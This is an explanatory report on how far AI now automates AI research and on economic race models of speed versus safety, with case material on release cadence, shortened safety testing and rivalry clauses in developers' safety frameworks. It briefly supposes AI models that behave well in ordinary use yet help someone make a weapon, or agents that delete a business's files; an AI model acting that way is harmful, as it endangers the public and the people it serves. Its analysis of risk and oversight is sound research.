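AI systems do some of the work of researchers, but they run on inference compute, so a developer can get more of this labour by assigning more chips to it. It can also get more by building a better model. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two:

AI research labour = inference compute × capability^g

The exponent g measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the current one. Estimates based on 2023 work range from 0.15 to 0.3. One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would then be worth as much as running about 16–35% more copies of the current model.

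A better model can also take on tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as a separate effect from doing the same tasks with less compute. The distinction is useful because research tasks depend on one another. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would go at most ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

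### What the companies report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it needs no human. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none had reached AL5.

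The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast unless the other 74% sped up too. Some of that 74% surely has sped up, since Claude helps with most of it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

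The agents still need a lot of help. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of their output. OpenAI also found that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they had more compute too, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents.

AI systems' judgment in research may be improving too. In an Anthropic test in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

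The companies collect nearly all of this evidence themselves, choose what to publish and benefit from looking advanced. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The companies' candour about failures counts in their favour, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks the companies measured are typical.

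METR ran an independent test with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. People had made 82 improvements, which together sped up training 33-fold. METR roughly estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. They found some gains cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars.

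Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones to people. More capable agents would find more improvements, so the result is better evidence about the models of early 2026 than about their successors. NanoGPT was also a hard test because people had already found so many of the possible improvements.

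### The dispute over self-sustaining acceleration

AI can speed up its own development without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. In their model this requires:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

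The first term is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. The paper sets it to 1 because efficiency and effort have both grown about threefold a year. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between ECI scores and training compute, and implies that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the condition holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, that upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

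The best available estimate is that each ECI point a model gains makes engineers about 9% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained roughly 16 ECI points since February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point.

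That figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would come to only 2–4% a point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and according to the paper, the newest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency had grown sixfold a year and nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would fall to about 9%. With tenfold growth it would be 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would be enough to meet it. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

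Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a similar shortfall, a factor of about four to seven, when it uses the METR survey's lower gains. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that every further gain takes more effort than the last. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* he adds that running more agents doesn't solve this, because extra copies help much more with finishing many tasks quickly than with solving harder ones.

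Naam also saw no acceleration in the data available in September. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, with its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, weakened that part of his case. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

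In August, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By November the company acknowledged that its pace could be double that of 2024–2025, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post promoting a video for the campaign group The Midas Project. The two statements are compatible because the first compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be without AI, while the second compares it with the pace in 2024–2025. If AI caused 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, for example, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still less than double.

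In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Cunningham and colleagues would agree that AI now contributes to its own progress, but their result concerns whether that contribution could keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. Anthropic is adding both, so it can move faster even if AI's contribution alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

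The 15% threshold also leaves out the compute and data that a developer can buy with revenue from a better model, so progress could accelerate at a developer with fast-growing sales even if its algorithms alone could not sustain the acceleration.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems within a few years. He thinks persistence produces results in both fields and that people have overlooked many possible gains. The comparison is strongest for tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with little compute, such as making code run faster. A new model design may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works.

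AI development could therefore progress quickly in the parts of training that are easy to check, then slow down when the other parts become bottlenecks. AI could also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Present evidence suggests that using AI to improve AI speeds up progress but cannot yet sustain the acceleration by itself. The evidence is close enough that a few months of better data from inside the companies could change that conclusion.

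### What automation does to the value of researchers and chips

In the earlier example, labour grew a thousandfold while research compute stayed the same. If each input were paid for what it added to research, compute would receive 99.9% of the total when the two are complements, because experiments would be the only scarce input. When they are substitutes, labour would receive 97%. But nearly all of that labour would be AI running on chips, so most of the money would go to the owners of compute in either case.

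Human researchers could still do well for a while. If people remain essential for a tenth of the work and AI does the rest at almost no cost, each hour of good human judgment would support ten times as much research as before. Pay would then rise beyond the offers of recent years. Researchers whose main skill is running experiments that someone else designed would lose out first.

This advantage lasts only as long as there are tasks that AI can't do. After that, a developer would have little reason to pay a researcher more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job. OpenAI's median researcher already uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, though OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models.

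*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. An earlier estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers' share fell while salaries kept rising, it would suggest that AI was taking over more of the work. But this would be a rough signal, because a rise in the price of memory chips would also lower that share.

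## What economic models of races predict about speed and safety

Since the 1970s, economists have used models of patent races to study how fast firms would go without competition, something executives' comments about their rivals can't show. In these models, several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole reward. Later models add the possibility that hurrying causes a disaster.

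### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined n identical firms that each spend an amount x at the start of the race. The money buys a success rate, h(x), which is the chance per year that a firm makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The success rates of independent firms add up, so:

expected time to the first success = 1 / (n · h(x))

If two firms each have a success rate of 0.25 a year, the first success takes two years on average. With four firms, it takes one year if each spends as much as before. In Loury's model, though, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win. The first success still comes sooner, because the lower spending only partly offsets the effect of the extra firms.

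Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reply to an earlier paper with the same main title, changed one assumption and got the opposite result for spending. In their model, firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them succeeds. A new rival makes the race likely to end sooner, which lowers the expected total cost of doing research at a high rate, so each firm spends more.

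Here is what happens in one example when the number of firms rises from two to four:

| Assumption | Change in each firm's spending | Expected time to first success |
|---|---|---|
| Firms don't react | none | 2.0 years falls to 1.0 |
| Firms pay everything at the start (Loury) | 27% lower | 2.0 years falls to 1.2 |
| Firms pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) | 50% higher per year | 2.0 years falls to 0.8 |

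The example assumes that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its success rate, and that firms discount future income by 5% a year.

Frontier developers have both kinds of cost. Anthropic owes most of its compute payments whether or not it uses the chips, which is closer to Loury's model. Its salaries, and the rentals it can cancel at short notice, are closer to Lee and Wilde's. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether one more competitor would make Anthropic spend more, but it does predict that some developer would reach the next capability sooner.

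Inventing something sooner isn't necessarily better, even if the invention poses no danger. In both models, each firm spends more than would be best for society because it counts its own improved chance of winning and ignores what its rivals lose. This result assumes that an invention is worth as much to the public as to its owner. If it is worth far more to the public, firms could easily spend too little.

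Past research gives a firm no advantage in either model. Gilbert's (2006) survey of the field, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that if enough accumulated research guarantees the discovery, a leader can keep its rivals from catching up, and they may as well give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* derives an extreme case in which two firms would both lose money if they both stayed in the race. In that case, even a tiny head start is enough to make the follower quit.

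Followers have more reason to continue when research is uncertain. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader sometimes relies on what it already knows while the follower spends more to catch up. Frontier AI looks more like this case, since the lead changes often and Meta spent billions on researchers in 2025 instead of dropping out.

### When competition discourages innovation

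More competition can also slow innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data on 311 listed firms. They measured innovation by counting patents, with more weight for those that later patents cited, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The peak was near the middle of their sample, where margins averaged about 5%.

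A successful invention can reduce competition, which would distort the comparison. The study therefore also looked at changes in competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and investigations by the competition authority. The curve still had an inverted-U shape.

In this model, a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it earns if it innovates and what it earns if it doesn't. Two firms with equally good technology make little money when competition is tough, so each has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that is behind makes little in any case, and tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up. As competition increases, level firms innovate faster and so don't stay level for long. Industries then spend more time with one firm leading and another that has little reason to catch up, and once competition is strong enough, this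 slows innovation overall.

On this account, competition should speed up Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while they are nearly level, but discourage smaller developers. The industry's position on the curve is hard to determine. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss would put it at the most competitive end of the scale, but the loss came from spending on future models, not from low prices. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation at companies that keep their best methods secret.

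Gilbert's survey adds that the effect of competition on research depends on whether an inventor can stop others from using the invention. Competition generally encourages research when inventors have exclusive rights and discourages it when they don't, because rivals then share the gains, though there are exceptions in both cases. AI developers have only weak exclusivity. Followers can match a frontier model after a year with a small fraction of the compute, so the reward for being first is mostly a temporary lead. The patent-race logic therefore applies in full only if a developer believes that a few months in front are worth a great deal.

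An established company also has an old business to lose. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains only the difference between its new profits and the old profits they replace, while a newcomer gains the whole amount. Google had less to gain from a chatbot than OpenAI did, because AI answers can replace searches that carry advertising. But this reason for waiting disappears once a rival is likely to succeed, because the old profits are then at risk whatever the monopolist does.

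### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put safety into the race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins.
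- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The cost of losing, e, measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

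Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, which gives it an almost 30% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if A wins. A then has to reduce its safety level to stay ahead, and B can respond again. This stops when A's safety level reaches 0.3, because B could then win only by taking no precautions, which makes a disaster certain. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

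Now let e be 0.5. If A stays at 0.6 and wins, B gets half the benefit of an AI that works 60% of the time, or 0.3. It would get no more by overtaking, so it has no reason to try, and A can keep its safety at 0.6. The general rule, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, is:

leader's safety = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

A leader can therefore afford twice as much safety if its lead doubles or if hostility halves. Without a lead it can afford none.

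Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

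The scales for capability and hostility are arbitrary, so only the direction of these differences is meaningful. More teams raise the risk because they usually leave a smaller gap between the best two, and more hostility raises it because gambling becomes more attractive than letting a rival win.

Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk compared with knowing nothing, because a team that learns it is in a close contest has a reason to take chances it otherwise wouldn't. A team may not know even its own capability. In 2013, AI researchers knew what money and people they had, but not how hard the problem was. But when hostility is low, full information can be safer than private information, as in the third row.

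Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### Races that last longer than one decision

The teams in the precipice model choose their level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other's choices. Safety research or institutional preparation advances steadily in the background. When the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

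A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let α − β be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race at full speed, and let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of that full speed. If both keep exactly to the pace of safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. Both would therefore be better off pacing themselves whenever:

yearly risk of disaster from racing > (1 − g) · (α − β)

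If racing made profits grow by 30% a year and safety progressed at half the speed of racing, the threshold would be 15% a year. Faster safety progress lowers the threshold, because the firms then give up less growth by staying safe.

But each firm also has to resist racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low and that racing stops being an equilibrium if it is high. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Profit-seeking companies could therefore hold back without a government rule, but only if they believe the danger is large and would hurt them too.

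Their result on information seems to contradict the precipice model. If a firm can hide a new capability before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest because the teams in their model cannot respond to one another. In a longer contest, openness helps because firms can respond to a rival that cheats. Developers release models repeatedly, so the newer result probably applies better to them. Anthropic had three unreleased models in autumn 2026, and in the newer economic model, delays of that kind make restraint harder.

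According to Fudenberg and Koh, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) study a related case in which developers differ in capability and are unsure how capable the others are.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how rivalry affects the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months. If they agreed to devote the share of compute to capability research that was best for all three together, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

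Developers in this model race for two reasons. Each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first, and each counts only the danger to itself, although its speed also endangers the others. Gan finds that the contest for the prize usually matters more. Removing the contest alone would eliminate over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk. The contest accounts for less of the difference if developers are first made to count all the danger they cause. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

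These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to put half their compute into research, as the scenario requires. The model includes only a few motives, so any speed that the others can't explain is attributed to the contest. Developers might hurry for other reasons, such as ambition or a belief that the danger is small.

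The slow path, which takes 69 months, also requires nearly halting research at first. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period only from 18 months to about 22. By the same formula, a delay to 69 months needs a research share of roughly 0.06%, though the growth of compute gradually makes up for the small share. The slow path is safer because it allows more time for safety research, and each year of that research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

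Gan also finds that when only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the safety benefit is lost. Complete openness, however, would end the race in Gan's analysis. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face all the danger that its own research created. Real open-weight releases are far from complete openness. Developers keep part of their research private and publish late, and foreign rivals can use what they do publish.

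### Risks that fall on one company

In other models, a careless company mainly endangers itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Unsafe always earns more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company that chose Unsafe more often is more likely to lose everything it earned, including any prize. Its rival keeps its own earnings.

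Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and elsewhere had pairs of people play an idealised race with the same Safe and Unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they report that the opponent's behaviour, early choices and fear of falling behind all led people to choose Unsafe. Taste for risk alone could not explain their choices. Participants in an experiment have far less at stake than company directors, and they don't answer to safety staff or lawyers. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that danger comes mainly from reckless individuals.

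### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a single winner. Today, several AI developers make large sales at once, and customers can use more than one of them. A developer that falls behind therefore loses less, which in the precipice model means a lower e and more safety. The single-winner assumption is more reasonable for a future AI so capable that its owner could stay ahead permanently. Developers who expect such a system may race hard now, even though today's market has room for several companies.

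The precipice model also treats safety purely as a handicap. Commenters in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work well in the real world. A business won't pay much for an agent that deletes its files. Suppose half of the effort a team spends on safety also improves its product, so its score is c − 0.5s. The leader's safety then becomes 2Δ / e. In the earlier example with e at 1, team A's safety level would be 0.6 instead of 0.3.

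This helps with failures that customers notice, but does much less for rare or hidden ones. For example, a model might behave well in ordinary use but help someone make a weapon. A developer can sell a reliable product and still skimp on precautions whose value nobody sees until something goes wrong.

Participants in the forum discussion also raised the absence of a government regulator. Fines, lawsuits or lost customers would make Unsafe less profitable in Domingos and Han's game, and could make it unprofitable in every round if they were large and certain enough. Such penalties are a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would destroy the company anyway, since a ruined company can't pay for the harm. They also have to come soon enough after the decision for the company's managers to care.

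### When holding back makes sense

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argued, without using a formal race model, that competition can lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that defects alone, and a bad result for all if nobody cooperates.

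Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if both held back than if both raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that racing alone also brings a risk of disaster that lowers its value from 4 to 2. A developer then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If a developer that held back alone got 0.5 instead of 0, because customers valued its caution, that threshold would fall to 33%.

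*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people.) The paper, which is mostly about rival actors such as countries, argues that racing is not in an actor's own interest, because the benefits of winning are smaller than people assume, the risks are larger, and racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, calling the situation a race can do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, companies race because they expect others to, and constant talk of a race would strengthen that expectation.

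The objection that AI development is not a race is convincing as a description, because companies compete year after year for customers, researchers and money, with no finish line, and several can do well. It is less convincing about incentives. A developer can still lose by being slow, and competition for customers can shorten testing even if nobody expects a permanent winner.

### Predictions to check

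Frequent releases can't show which model is right, because nearly all the models predict fast development, and a sudden rise in demand would also speed it up without any rivalry. More useful tests look for differences between companies or changes over time.

The precipice model predicts that a developer will test for less time when its closest rival is catching up in capability and for longer when it has a comfortable lead. To check this, researchers would need to know when each company finished training and what it believed about its rivals at the time, since public benchmark scores can lag by months. If clear leaders cut testing just as much as developers with close rivals, that would count against the model and suggest that something else, perhaps demand, determined how long they tested.

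Models differ in what they predict for companies that fall behind. Tougher competition should discourage them in Aghion and colleagues' model, while in Doraszelski's simulations they may spend more than the leader, and the laboratory experiment suggests they would take more risks. Data on research budgets and safety staffing at developers outside the top three would help test these predictions. The arrival of a strong new competitor would test Loury's model against Lee and Wilde's, if researchers could separate its effect from the effects of changes in chip prices and revenue.

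Disclosures about unreleased models can also test these predictions. METR's November report revealed Anthropic's unreleased models to everyone at once. If information makes races more dangerous, rivals should have shortened their testing after learning how close or far behind they were. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, regular reports like this should instead make it easier for companies to hold back together. One report in a month with eight launches isn't enough to tell which prediction is right, but a series of reports might be.

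If one developer slows down by itself, Gan's model predicts that the others will slow only a little. If they slowed as much as the first, that would suggest each had been waiting for another to move first. If companies are careful because of their customers, they can be expected to spend mainly on preventing failures that customers can see, and much less on preventing the rare disasters that these models are about.

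## What competition has done to release dates, testing and safety commitments

No model since GPT-4 has led for long. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models on its Capabilities Index between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median leader kept first place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days.

### Who overtakes whom

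These figures count models. First place passed between companies much less often, because OpenAI's models often overtook other OpenAI models. For example, o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. According to the dates and scores Epoch AI published with the count, OpenAI's models led for all but about three weeks of the year from June 10, 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for those three weeks, from November 18 until GPT-5.2 overtook it on December 11.

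Many of the leads were also tiny. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. According to ProPakistani (2026), Epoch AI announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, becoming the first Anthropic model to lead since 2024. Epoch AI's table of leaders puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points, with uncertainty of about 11 points around each score.

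The lead has moved between companies again since then. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 passed Astra in November by five points, about four months of progress at the recent rate.

Releases have become more frequent too. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a personal blog post, dated 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026:

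| Average days between flagship releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven companies | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Much of the change in the first row comes from new companies entering the field. Segreto also thinks part of the last halving was a one-time effect, because developers stopped saving improvements for a yearly launch and began to release them in smaller steps. Google's gap widened in 2026. The counts are approximate. Segreto lists no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026.

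### Do launches cluster?

One launch often seems to set off another. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry of model announcements". Claude Opus 4.5 followed six days later and GPT-5.2 after another 17 days. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that month's launches as a synchronized burst, in which developers expected one another to release around the Lunar New Year. It lists the launches but doesn't compare their clustering with what would be expected by chance.

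When two rivals launch models within the same week, the timing is weak evidence that one was responding to the other, because launches would often fall that close together by chance. If seven companies released models at random, with an average of 14 days between launches as in 2025, any given launch would be followed by another within six days about 35% of the time. With the 2026 average of eight days, the figure is 53%.

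In Segreto's figures for 2026, the median gap between releases was seven days, which is no sign that launches came in bunches. With random dates, the median would be about 70% of the average gap, or 5.5 days. Bunching would normally lower it further, because many very short gaps would offset a few long ones. This check is rough, since 23 releases are too few to rule out bunching and it would miss a company that moved its launch by only a day or two.

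No published study seems to have tested whether frontier developers time their launches around rivals or earnings dates. The closest studies only suggest why they might. *Racing to Release* (2026) looked at modified versions of open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that versions released among many competitors received less recognition. If frontier launches work the same way, a developer has a reason to avoid a rival's launch day. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with high exposure to AI did better than shares with low exposure in the days around 65 major release dates. Companies could want to exploit that, but the study didn't examine how they chose the dates.

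Some launches have come shortly before quarterly results or a share pricing. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, just before its quarterly results, to counter the impression that it had fallen behind, according to The Business Times. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, nine days before the company priced its shares. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the day before Anthropic's pricing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes the timing but offers no evidence that OpenAI planned it.

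In the six days between one launch and the next, a company can bring forward a frontier model that is nearly ready, but it can't train a new one. The main work left on a nearly ready model is testing.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, when it had previously given them months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. For o3, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of rivals.

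OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be right, because automation saves a lot of time on tests that already exist but helps less in finding a danger nobody thought to look for.

Six months of testing is also a demanding standard for a company that releases models so often. With 35 days between flagships, OpenAI would have to test about five models at once. Many of those releases are smaller steps than GPT-4 was and may need less testing. But waiting would still hurt a company commercially, because with a new leader every seven weeks, three or four other models would typically take first place during a six-month delay.

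For 2026, it is easier to find out who tested a model than how long they had to test it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* names the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but doesn't give the length of their access. The two are the same model with different safeguards.

The dates of training and release give only a rough range for the time between the two. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR's November report calls Model 3. If Model 3 was one of the three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, its release came at least nine days and at most a little over four months later. Some of that time may have gone into further training or preparing the product.

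Evaluators don't always test the model that customers get. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. That made it a more cautious test of the danger that AI could speed up its own development. For other dangers, an early version could be weaker or behave differently, so a developer would need to repeat at least some of the tests on the released model.

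More time for testing wouldn't settle every question, because somebody still has to judge what the results mean. In one of Anthropic's tests, specialists used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk. Zvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

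Zvi also disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic made that decision only days after METR estimated that progress at the company had become about 1.9 times as fast. METR's figure refers to a newer internal model, Model 4, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but Zvi thinks the models are too close in ability for Anthropic to be confident. There is no evidence that competition influenced the decision. But a company in a hurry can more easily persuade itself that it is still below a threshold when the threshold has no number attached.

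### What safety frameworks say about rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all included provisions about competitors in theirs.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

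In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own use of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. It reasons that one company's precautions do little to protect society if another releases an equally dangerous model without them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Until then it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, *Semafor* reported that month.

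OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has done something careless in public, and it has promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders would know. Anthropic's exception depends on how close its competitors are, so it could apply even if they were all as careful as Anthropic.

Anthropic's condition for a pause, that it hold a significant lead, may rarely be met. The median leader stays in first place for seven weeks, often by only a point or two, so few developers have a significant lead. Fable 5.2's five-point lead might qualify. But Anthropic can't see OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models, just as they couldn't see Anthropic's until METR reported on them.

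The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. Gan's model gives this some support, because in it rivals only partly match one developer's slowdown. The drawback is that each company's safeguards come to depend on those of its least careful competitor. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the competitor, but that still allows very weak safeguards if the competitor has almost none.

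These commitments are the most direct evidence of what competition may have changed, because the companies name their rivals as a reason. They show what a company would allow itself to do under pressure, but not that it has done so. In summer 2026, Anthropic stopped some of its training even though its policy by then made stopping easier to avoid.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Because AI now contributes to the company's research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to an Associated Press report published by KSAT.

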